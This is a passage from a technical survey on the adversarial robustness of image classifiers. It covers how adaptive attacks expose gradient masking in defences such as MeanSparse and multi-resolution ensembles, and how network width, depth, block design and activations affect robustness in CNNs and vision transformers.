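| ImageNet ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | – | 58.22% |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.0 to 2.1 points of robust accuracy, enough for first place on both CIFAR ℓ∞ leaderboards. The adaptive attack lowered the scores by 2.2 to 3.1 points. All six networks with MeanSparse now have lower robust accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy than their unmodified versions.

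The comparison is reasonably fair to MeanSparse because the unmodified networks have no flat step to get around, so BPDA would reduce to the ordinary APGD that AutoAttack already runs on them. Some of the deficits are tiny, such as 13 of the 5,000 ImageNet images for ConvNeXt-L. The results are good evidence that MeanSparse does not help, but only the 2.13-point loss on RaWRN-70-16 suggests that it does much harm.

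### Neural ODE blocks and k-winners-take-all

A Neural ODE block treats a network's features as the starting point of a differential equation and solves it numerically to produce its output. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses equations whose solutions settle at stable points, so that the effect of a small perturbation should die away. But if nearby inputs all end up in nearly the same place, the derivative of the output with respect to the input also shrinks towards zero, so this stability may also remove the gradient that gradient-based attacks need.

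The block sits on a WRN-70-16 that scores 66.56% by itself. The combined network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 4.72 points. Adding a transfer attack that used APGD images made on the WRN-70-16 alone lowered the score to 64.20%, 2.36 points below the network without the block. The transfer attack needed no gradients through the solver. The block raised clean accuracy from 92.23% to 93.73%, so its real effect resembles the usual trade of robustness for clean accuracy.

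K-winners-take-all replaces the activation function in each layer with one that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A very small change in the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the output jump. The gradient is correct for the values currently kept but misleading once that set changes.

Croce and colleagues describe how stronger attacks lowered the robust accuracy of the DenseNet-121 with this activation. Its designers had reported 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Within AutoAttack, Square Attack, which uses only random search, lowered the score by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. This strongly suggests masking, since gradient attacks have more information and should rarely do worse than random search. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced robust accuracy to 7.40%. In an adaptive evaluation, an adversarially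 trained ResNet-18 with the same activation had 0.16% robust accuracy.

Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The warning is useful, but it can miss masking if a component also defeats Square Attack's random search, because all four attacks then fail and there is no gap to trigger it.

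### The multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more ambitious redesign. Its network receives four copies of each CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts, and contrast and colour changes. The copies are stacked into one 12-channel input. A ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet processes this input, and small linear classifiers predict the class from many of its intermediate layers as well as the last one. The design was motivated by an experiment in which images that fooled the final layer still produced correct predictions at most earlier layers.

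A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no single layer can dominate. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers and takes the third-highest resulting score for each class. If an attacker changes one layer's prediction, a different layer may then supply the third-highest score.

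Without adversarial training, an ensemble of three such networks had 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The leading models at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the ensemble's accuracy to 78.13% and 51.28%, which would have been records on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the 71.88% result has a standard error of about four percentage points.

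The reported robust accuracy also depended on how correct classifications were counted. For the ensembles without adversarial training, the same results list 68.75% and 37.32% after AutoAttack's second attack. The higher headline figures appear to come from feeding the attacked images back into the network, which draws new noise each time and so classifies some of them correctly again. By the stricter count, the CIFAR-100 ensemble without adversarial training was already below the leader.

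Zhang and colleagues trained the defence from its official code and found two warning signs. The plotted loss around an image had many spikes, most of which vanished when they switched off the randomness. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation again. It passed this test only 60% of the time, so the attack was missing adversarial examples known to exist. AutoAttack's warning could not have helped because its version for randomised networks leaves out Square Attack.

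They then built up a stronger attack in steps. The results below are averages of ten runs on 100 images from each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging gradients over the noise (EoT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging, more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
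| Best of this attack and a similar one with APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21.4 points, comes from replacing CrossMax, the rule for combining layers, with a plain average when generating the attack. The resulting adversarial images also fool the full defence, even though gradients through CrossMax would not have found them. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from CrossMax making adversarial images hard to find.

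An earlier version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack's perturbations were too large. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the table gives their corrected results. For the new PGD attack, they saved the adversarial images to disk and checked them with a separate script.

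Some disagreement remains. Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger, adversarially trained models because nobody had released them. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience mistook an attacked image of a house for a road and one of the sea for a mountain, as the network had. This is weak evidence for a general claim because it covers only two selected images and the audience had a short list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful. Even if Fort is right about both points, robust accuracy a little above 20% would be about half the leading CIFAR-100 score.

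Fort and Lakshminarayanan treated their network's human-interpretable perturbations as a sign of robustness. Many robust networks have interpretable gradients, but this network had them despite a robust accuracy of only about 11% on CIFAR-10.

### Attack strength on transformers

Researchers developed and tested AutoAttack mostly on convolutional networks, so it could be weaker on transformers and make them look more robust than they are. A plausible cause is the softmax in attention layers, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Very large scores can make its gradient round to 0, especially at low numerical precision. AutoAttack's second loss corrects for this in the network's final scores, but not inside attention layers.

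Evidence on how much this matters is indirect. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran a large pool of attacks on ten robust ImageNet networks and recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each of 1,000 images. This gives the lowest curve of robust accuracy against ε that the pool can produce. AutoAttack's score is the area between clean accuracy and its own curve, as a percentage of the area between clean accuracy and the pool's curve. A score of 100% means AutoAttack matched the pool's curve at every ε.

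The last column below multiplies each ℓ∞ score's shortfall by the network's clean accuracy in the Model Zoo. This gives an upper limit on how much AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy, on average, across the range of ε.

| Network | AutoAttack's score | Average overestimate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-50-2 | 99.61% | 0.3 points |
| ResNet-50 (Robustness library) | 99.55% | 0.3 points |
| ResNet-50 (*Fast is better than free*) | 98.49% | 0.8 points |
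| XCiT | 99.24% | 0.6 points |
| Swin | 98.31% | 1.3 points |

AutoAttack looks slightly weaker on the Swin than on most of the residual networks, but XCiT falls between the two ResNet-50s. Under ℓ2 attacks, XCiT has the highest AutoAttack score of all ten networks (97.77%) and Swin the lowest (93.67%). Both are transformers, so attention alone can't explain that pattern. Training may explain part of it. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained the Swin by penalising large gradients on clean images instead of training on attacked ones, and smaller gradients could make the network harder to attack whatever its architecture.

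Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at only ten values of ε per network and drew straight lines between the results, which can distort the area. The attacks in their pool are also general-purpose, with none designed for attention, so they could all share the same weakness. On this evidence, AutoAttack's bias between the two families probably averages about one point, which is too small to explain a ten-point gap between a transformer and a convolutional network but large enough to reverse a close ranking.

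Increasing the perturbation size can also reverse a ranking. The Swin is more robust than the WRN-50-2 at the standard ε of 4/255, but the WRN-50-2 is more robust when ε is large enough.

### Which architecture claims need an adaptive attack

A robustness claim needs to be tested with an adaptive attack if the new component rounds, thresholds, sorts or selects values, adds randomness, or runs a solver. New ways of combining predictions also need this test, although it sometimes makes little difference. MixedNUTS, which mixes a standard and a robust classifier nonlinearly, lost only 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 under an attack adapted to it. Components added after training deserve particular suspicion because training never included attacks on the final network.

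Among tests that need little compute, the most informative is a transfer attack from the same network without the component. If the component adds robustness, the modified network should still have higher robust accuracy than the original when it is tested on the original's adversarial images as well as its own. The Neural ODE block failed this test. A gain of one or two points under AutoAttack alone should not count as evidence for such a component, because MeanSparse showed gains of that size on three networks and all those gains disappeared.

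Gains from changing width or depth carry much less risk of shrinking under stronger attacks. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 11 plain residual networks, from PreActResNet-18 to WRN-106-16, have also been tested with MultiTargeted, an attack that tries many wrong classes in turn. It lowered their scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack, MALT, lowered the score of the leading WRN-70-16 by 0.01 points and that of a WRN-28-10 by 0.06. The XCiT entries show no drop, but neither leaderboard records an outside attack on them.

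A wider or deeper network repeats operations that the smaller one already has, so gradients pass through both in the same way. A weakness in the attack therefore tends to inflate both networks' robustness scores by similar amounts, leaving the gap between them largely unchanged. With Gowal and colleagues' training, the gap between PreActResNet-18 and WRN-70-16 was 7.48 points under AutoAttack and 7.60 after the extra attack. This argument applies only when both sizes are trained the same way, because training can still cause plain networks to mask gradients, for example by learning very large output scores.

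## Experiments that change one part of a convolutional network

A controlled experiment changes one feature of the network and keeps the data, training method and attack the same, so a gain larger than run-to-run noise must come from that feature. Most such experiments start from a WideResNet. On CIFAR-10, better designs typically add one to three percentage points of robust accuracy, but the gain usually shrinks as training improves.

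### Width and depth under one recipe

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports a grid of networks with four depths and three widths, all trained with plain adversarial training and early stopping. Each cell gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, first without added images and then with 500,000 added real images.

| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
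|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

Doubling the width of WRN-28-10 improves robustness by 0.98 points without extra images and 1.49 points with them, but it quadruples the parameters to about 146 million. Going from 28 to 46 layers improves robustness by 1.22 and 0.99 points, respectively, and needs only about 65 million parameters, so depth gains more robustness per added parameter here.

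Differences between neighbouring cells in the table mean little, because ten repeats of WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. The table gives the average of those ten runs for WRN-28-10 but the better of two runs, chosen on validation images, for every other network. This makes the larger networks look slightly better than they are.

### Why a wider network can be less robust

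In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) report a case where extra width did not help. When they trained 34-layer WideResNets with TRADES at its usual setting of β = 6, raising the width factor from 5 to 10 lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.45% to 54.18%.

To explain this, they split robustness into two requirements. The network must classify the clean image correctly, and its prediction must stay the same for every perturbation within ε. Perturbation stability is their term for the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether or not the prediction is correct. The wider network had higher clean accuracy (84.90% against 84.44%) but lower stability (67.25% against 68.27%), and the loss of stability outweighed the gain in accuracy.

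The weight β controls this balance, and earlier researchers had tuned it on a small ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues tried six values of β for each width.

| Width | Robust accuracy at β = 6 | Best β | Robust accuracy at best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

When β is tuned separately for each width, the widest network is the most robust. The same reversal occurs in plain adversarial training when the weight on the robust part of the loss is tuned this way. Width 5 has higher robust accuracy than width 10 at the ordinary weight (50.87% versus 50.12%), but lower robust accuracy when each uses its best weight (54.36% versus 55.78%).

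Much of the disagreement about width therefore comes from reusing settings that suit small networks. Wu and colleagues proposed a faster way to tune. They measure the ratio between the clean and robust parts of the loss on a thin network, then adjust β while training the wide network to keep the same ratio. This gave 56.46% for WRN-34-10 in 50 GPU-hours, compared with 192 GPU-hours for the full search.

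Wider networks still did better in the *Uncovering the Limits* grid, which used one training recipe throughout, so retuning doesn't explain all of the gain from width. The paper's strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may have kept the wide networks stable. Removing weight decay lowered its WRN-28-10 result by 5.06 points, but neither paper tested how this effect changes with width.

### Less capacity in the last stage

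The effect of extra width or depth also depends on where in the network it is added. A WRN-34-10 has three stages of five residual blocks each. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, 125 networks in all, and trained them identically on CIFAR-10. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under PGD varied by about six points. The standard layout ranked 45th.

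The five best networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best one had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and used 22 million parameters, less than half as many as the standard network. Part of its lead may be luck, since it was picked from 125 candidates. But in follow-up tests on single stages, removing blocks from the last stage also raised robustness, while removing them from either of the first two stages lowered it.

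Narrowing the last stage worked slightly better than shortening it. Cutting its width from 10 to 4 raised accuracy under PGD from about 52% to 54.99% and left the network with 17 million parameters. But removing the stage entirely lowered accuracy by two points.

Doubling all the widths of this narrowed network gives WRN-34-R, with widths 20, 20 and 8. It has 68.1 million parameters, so WRN-34-12, with 66.5 million, is the fair comparison by parameter count. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R scored 0.85 points higher than WRN-34-12 with plain adversarial training and 1.63 points higher with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.78 and 0.38 points. A ResNet-50 with a narrower last stage and the same total size gained 0.66 points on ImageNet under PGD.

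WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 still differ in compute. Channels double and resolution halves from one stage of a WideResNet to the next, so a convolution in the last stage has 16 times as many weights as one in the first stage but applies them at a sixteenth of the positions. All three stages therefore need about the same compute, although the last one holds about three quarters of the parameters. Moving parameters into earlier stages thus makes the network slower.

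*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that WRN-34-R uses 19.1 billion operations per image, while WRN-34-12 uses 9.6 billion. WRN-34-R is more robust than WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100. Its lead is only 0.60 and 0.03 points over WRN-46-14, which uses similar compute (18.6 billion operations) but has about twice as many parameters. A smaller last stage is thus a good way to save memory, but much of its apparent gain in robustness comes from extra compute.

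### Redesigned blocks and scaling rules

Huang and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks to find a better residual block and a better way to enlarge a network. The basic WideResNet block has two 3-by-3 convolutions. They recommend these changes:

- Pre-activation is the same ordering as in PreActResNet-18. WideResNets already have it, and moving the activation after the convolution makes their basic block much less robust.
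- A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels with a 1-by-1 convolution, applies the 3-by-3 convolution to the smaller set, and then restores the original number.
- Aggregated convolution splits the 3-by-3 convolution into parallel groups of channels.
- Hierarchical convolution passes the result for one group of channels on to the next, so that a single block combines information from areas of several sizes.
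- Residual squeeze-and-excitation (SE) rescales each channel by a factor computed from the channels' averages over the whole image, and adds a direct path around this step.

The table shows accuracy as the changes are added one at a time to a network the size of WRN-70-16, trained with TRADES. All versions have 262 to 270 million parameters and need about 39 billion operations. Accuracy is measured under 40-step CW, a gradient attack designed to raise a wrong class's score above the correct class's.

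| Block | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54.52% | 27.24% |
| Bottleneck | 55.07% | 28.61% |
| + aggregated convolution | 55.53% | 28.80% |
| + hierarchical convolution | 56.94% | 29.65% |
| + residual SE | 57.78% | 29.91% |

The block gains 3.26 points on CIFAR-10 at almost no cost in size or compute. Hierarchical convolution contributes the most.

To study scaling, Huang and colleagues varied the balance between depth and width at fixed compute. Robustness peaked when the ratio of total blocks to the sum of the widening factors was about 7 to 3, and fell quickly in networks that were deeper and narrower than that. They divided the blocks among the stages 2:2:1 and the widths 2:2.5:1, which again leaves the last stage small. Their smallest network, WRN-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widths 5, 7 and 3. It needs about as many operations as WRN-28-10, which has 4 blocks of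 width 10 in each stage. After TRADES training on CIFAR-10, WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters. The number of operations is only a rough guide to training time, though, because a GPU has to run a deep network's layers one after another.

RobustBench lists the largest size, WRN-A4, at 65.79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The WRN-70-16 from *Uncovering the Limits* has 65.87%. Both networks were trained with extra real images. The redesigned network roughly matches the older one, although their training differed.

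*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) looked for rules that also hold on ImageNet. The same group's earlier paper, *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), compared components under fixed parameter budgets and listed 18 guidelines. *Robust Principles* reduces these to three rules, using a ResNet-50 with fast adversarial training that reaches 30.59% accuracy under PGD.

The rule for depth and width divides the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks, then averages the results over every stage except the last. For ResNet-50 this gives (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32. Among randomly sampled networks, the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, so ResNet-50 is too wide for its depth. The same formula gives 60 for WRN-28-10 and 10.9 for WRN-A1, which falls within that range. Two searches on different datasets arrived at similar proportions, which makes the preference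 for deep, narrow networks more credible.

Peng and colleagues' rule for the stem, the layers that first shrink the image, is to keep it convolutional but move one of its two halvings into the first residual block, which adds 2.49 points. Their rule for the residual block is to use SE, which adds 2.05 points, and a smooth activation function, which adds up to 3.48. Applying all the rules raised accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet from 39.78% to 46.26% for ResNet-101 and from 42.00% to 48.94% for WRN-101-2.

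The two groups disagree about SE. Huang and colleagues found that the standard version, without the extra direct path, lowered accuracy under CW by 0.55 points on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the reduction ratio r, which sets how much SE compresses the channel averages before computing the factors. Huang and colleagues used r = 16, while ResNet-50 gained with r = 4. In Peng and colleagues' tests on a WideResNet, robustness fell as r grew, but it dropped below that of the network without SE only when r exceeded 32. So r = 16 can't fully explain the loss Huang and colleagues found, and the type of block or the training recipe probably matters too.

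Applying the three rules to WRN-70-16 produces RaWRN-70-16, which had 1.31 points higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Peng and colleagues' experiments (66.33% against 65.02%). On the leaderboard, where both networks had much stronger training with 50 million synthetic images, RaWRN-70-16 leads by only 0.38 points (71.07% against 70.69%), or 38 test images, with almost identical clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points between runs of a WRN-28-10, which implies about 0.17 for the difference between two runs. The advantage is probably real, but the leaderboard comparison includes only one trained network of each kind.

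### Why smooth activations help

The usual activation function, ReLU, outputs max(0, x), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. SiLU outputs x/(1 + e^(−x)), which is close to ReLU for large positive and negative inputs, but its slope changes gradually. Adversarial training uses gradients both to find the perturbation and to update the weights. When the slope jumps, the gradient at one point is a poorer guide to the loss a short step away, so the attack used in training is weaker and the weight updates are less useful.

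*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this explanation on ImageNet with Parametric Softplus, another smooth approximation of ReLU. Keeping ReLU in the forward pass but using the smooth function's slope in the backward pass raised robust accuracy from 33% to 36.9%. Using the smooth function in both passes raised it to 38.7%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Better gradients alone therefore account for about two thirds of the gain.

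Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained 3.48 points from SiLU and 2.53 from GELU, a similar function. It gained less from versions of SiLU whose shape it learned during training than from SiLU itself.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function has a smaller and less reliable effect on CIFAR-10. In *Uncovering the Limits*, SiLU added 0.60 points without extra images and 1.13 with them, but ELU and Softplus, which are also smooth, did worse than ReLU. Huang and colleagues found that ReLU beat smooth functions in most cases under a 100-epoch recipe, but SiLU did better after longer training with weight averaging. Smooth functions also needed different weight decay, so replacing ReLU without retuning it can hide the benefit.

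The strength of the training attack may explain the difference between datasets. The ImageNet experiments used weak training attacks with few steps, so each gradient mattered more. The CIFAR-10 experiments used ten steps, which can correct some of the errors from a misleading gradient.

### Architecture search

Architecture search uses an algorithm to choose a network's design, usually by looking for a good cell, a small pattern of operations that the network repeats many times. Huang and colleagues compared hand-designed networks with three found by searches for robustness, using the same TRADES training recipe and about 5 billion operations for each. Their RobustResNet-A1 combines their new block and scaling rule.

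| Network | Design | Parameters | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | searched | 33.3M | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | searched | 32.5M | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| AdvRush | searched | 32.6M | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| WRN-28-10 | by hand | 36.5M | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | by hand | 19.2M | 54.42% | 26.75% |

Of the three searched networks, only AdvRush clearly beats WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and RobustResNet-A1 beats all three on both datasets. One likely reason is that the searches changed the cell but left depth, width and activation functions to human designers.

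Researchers have also built datasets that cover an entire search space. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) attacked ordinarily trained versions of all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, where a cell has six connections and each connection uses one of five operations. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) trained networks from the same space adversarially and found that a design that looks robust after ordinary training may not be robust after adversarial training, so the earlier results are a limited guide to practical defences. In the later dataset, a design's robustness on one image dataset also correlates highly with its robustness on others, so a search on small images can help choose a network for larger ones.

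### Theory of width, depth and initialisation

Theoretical work mostly studies how fast a network's output can change as its input moves. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between the two changes. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients* proves an upper bound on its expected value for a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights and activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1:

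L ≤ ∏ⱼ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

Here hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. Wider layers make each factor larger if σⱼ stays fixed, and deeper networks have more factors. If σⱼ instead shrinks as 1/√hⱼ, as it does under common initialisations, a layer between two others of equal width contributes a factor of 2 however wide it is. Training also makes the weights dependent on one another, which violates the theorem's assumption.

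In a related result, Wu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH) for a network of width m and depth H. Their proof assumes a very wide, fully connected ReLU network whose first and last layers stay fixed and whose other weights barely move from their starting values, which theorists call lazy training. This upper bound allows wider networks to be more sensitive but does not prove that they are. Wu and colleagues provide stronger evidence by measuring gradients in real WideResNets during training and finding larger ones in wider networks.

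Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study average robustness rather than the worst case that an attacker looks for. They prove that extra width harms robustness when a network has too few parameters for its training data, and helps when it has more than enough. In lazy training, extra depth helps with LeCun initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 1/n in a layer with n inputs. Extra depth harms robustness with He initialisation, where the variance is 2/n, and with neural tangent kernel scaling.

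A plausible reason is that ReLU sets about half the units to zero. Signals and perturbations therefore shrink at every layer when the weights have variance 1/n, while a variance of 2/n compensates for the loss. Zhu and colleagues show that width helps robustness outside lazy training, but their result covers only a two-layer ReLU network.

These results explain why a general rule about width or depth is unlikely, but they are a poor guide to designing a WideResNet, because adversarial training moves the weights far from their initial values, and residual connections and normalisation change how signals grow with depth. In the experiments on residual networks, depth was usually the better use of a fixed budget, although the subtitle of Zhu and colleagues' paper describes width as good and depth as bad.

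### Design compared with size and data

The table lists the CIFAR-10 comparisons available for both weaker and stronger training, all evaluated with AutoAttack. RobustResNet-A4, the largest version of Huang and colleagues' network, has 147 million parameters and uses about as much compute as WRN-70-16.

| New design and its baseline | Training | Baseline | New design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
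| RobustResNet-A1, WRN-28-10 | TRADES, 100 epochs | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.76 |
| | 400 epochs, stronger augmentation | 57.50% | 59.39% | 1.89 |
| | 400 epochs, 500,000 real images | 62.80% | 63.70% | 0.90 |
| RobustResNet-A4, WRN-70-16 | TRADES, 100 epochs | 52.80% | 56.29% | 3.49 |
| | 400 epochs, stronger augmentation | 60.07% | 61.10% | 1.03 |
| WRN-34-R, WRN-34-12 | TRADES, 100 epochs | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 |
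| | 400 epochs, 500,000 real images | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 |
| RaWRN-70-16, WRN-70-16 | Peng and colleagues' experiments | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

In every pair, the gain is smaller when training is stronger. Some baselines for stronger training come from other papers, so small differences in recipe affect those rows, but WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 came from the same experiments and their gap also shrank. Better designs may partly make up for limited data, for example by reducing robust overfitting, and so add less when images are plentiful. SiLU is an exception, since it helped more with extra images.

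With the 100-epoch recipe, design matters more than size. Replacing WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16 adds 1.14 points and uses seven times the parameters, while replacing it with RobustResNet-A1 adds 2.76 points and uses about half the parameters of WRN-28-10. With 100 million synthetic images, the same increase in size adds 2.72 points, more than the 0.38 points that RaWRN-70-16 gained with 50 million. Both gains are much smaller than the 8.73 points that a WRN-70-16 gained in 2020 when it was trained with extra real images.

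Design has a larger effect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues' rules added 6.48 points to ResNet-101, while replacing that network with the ordinary WRN-101-2, which has more than twice as many parameters, added 2.22. Much of the difference between the datasets may come from the activation function, since SiLU alone added 3.48 points to the ResNet-50 on ImageNet but only 0.60 to 1.13 points to a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

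## Convolutional networks and transformers under matched training

A convolutional network and a transformer are harder to compare than two WideResNets because they normally use different optimisers, augmentations and activation functions. When researchers match enough of these on ImageNet, the best networks of each family have robust accuracies within a few points of each other under the ℓ∞ attack used in training. The differences are larger under attacks in other norms, and much of that gap comes from the first few layers rather than from attention.

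### The 2021 disagreement

Three studies attacked networks that had undergone standard training and reached different conclusions. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi et al., 2021) and *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham et al., 2021) found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) found the two equally vulnerable to an attacker who knows the weights.

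The studies' measurements agree more closely than their conclusions. The table lists some of their ImageNet results in order of perturbation size. The AutoAttack rows come from Shao and colleagues, the PGD rows from Benz and colleagues, and the APGD row from Mahmood and colleagues.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Attack | ViT | ResNet-50 or variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26/255 | AutoAttack | 48.1% | 13.2% |
| 0.3/255 | PGD | 36.4% | 13.7% |
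| 0.77/255 | AutoAttack | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| 1/255 | PGD | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 2.55/255 | AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3/255 | PGD | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15.8/255 | APGD | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ViTs are much more robust than the convolutional networks only when ε is far below the standard 4/255. At 4/255, ordinary networks of either kind have no robustness.

Even the lead at small ε may not come from the architecture. Shao and colleagues used public checkpoints. Their ViT-S/16 had 49 million parameters and was pre-trained on 14 million images, while their ResNet-50 variant had 25 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet. They argued that a single recipe could favour some networks, so each should keep the settings its designers had tuned. This is a reasonable way to find out which published network is more robust, but not why. In the same experiment, a pre-trained ViT-B/16 scored 39.8% at the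 smallest ε. Another ViT-B/16 scored 59.8%, a difference of 20 points due to training alone. It was trained without the extra images but with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Swin-S, also a transformer, scored only 7.9%.

Benz and colleagues acknowledged that using public models makes it nearly impossible to rule out other factors. One is clean accuracy, because their attack success rate includes images the network already got wrong. At 0.1/255, the success rate was 44.9% for a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet and 35.8% for ResNet-50, which made the ViT look weaker. But the ViT misclassified 20.8% of the images before any attack, and the ResNet 7.0%. The attack added 24.1 points for the ViT and 28.8 for the ResNet, so by this measure the ResNet was weaker.

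Shao and colleagues also tested whether spatial frequency could explain the difference. They filtered PGD perturbations to leave only the coarse patterns or only the fine ones. At ε = 0.01, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy under the fine patterns, against 3.3% for the ResNet-50 variant. Under the coarse patterns, the ResNet did slightly better, with 59.0% against 55.8%. These ordinarily trained convolutional networks seem to rely more on fine detail, although the differences in pre-training affect this comparison too.

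### Two ways of matching the training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained their own networks: ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a 22-million-parameter ViT with a recipe designed to work on ImageNet without extra data. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, the two had almost identical clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). At ε = 0.001, the transformer led by 4.3 points (22.1% against 17.8%), while the gap between the two networks in the first row of the table above was 35 points.

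Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using a single attack step per update.

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

With its usual ReLU activation, the ResNet was nine points less robust than the transformer. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the transformer's activation function, removed the gap.

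Bai and colleagues could not easily match the optimiser and augmentation, so these still differed. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser, and became unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation. DeiT-S trained with the ResNet's recipe, but lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points under PGD. DeiT-S's own recipe also failed at first, leaving about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack, until Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. Their result therefore compares two networks of similar size and clean accuracy, each trained with a recipe that works for it.

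In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation and learning-rate schedule, but used SGD for convolutional networks and AdamW for transformers. The five most robust models under AutoAttack were all ViTs or close relatives. Swin behaved more like a convolutional network, which Tang and colleagues attributed to its local attention windows and shrinking feature maps.

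With the same light augmentation, ResNet-50 reached 76.3% clean accuracy and ViT-B/16 only 66.7%. When Tang and colleagues trained the ViT with a recipe designed for transformers, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, but its accuracy under the worst of several attacks at 0.5/255 fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. The light augmentation therefore seems to have made the ViT less accurate on clean images but more robust. The ranking of architectures also depended on ε. Under PGD, DeiT did better than ResNeXt, a ResNet with grouped convolutions, at 0.5/255 but worse at 2/255.

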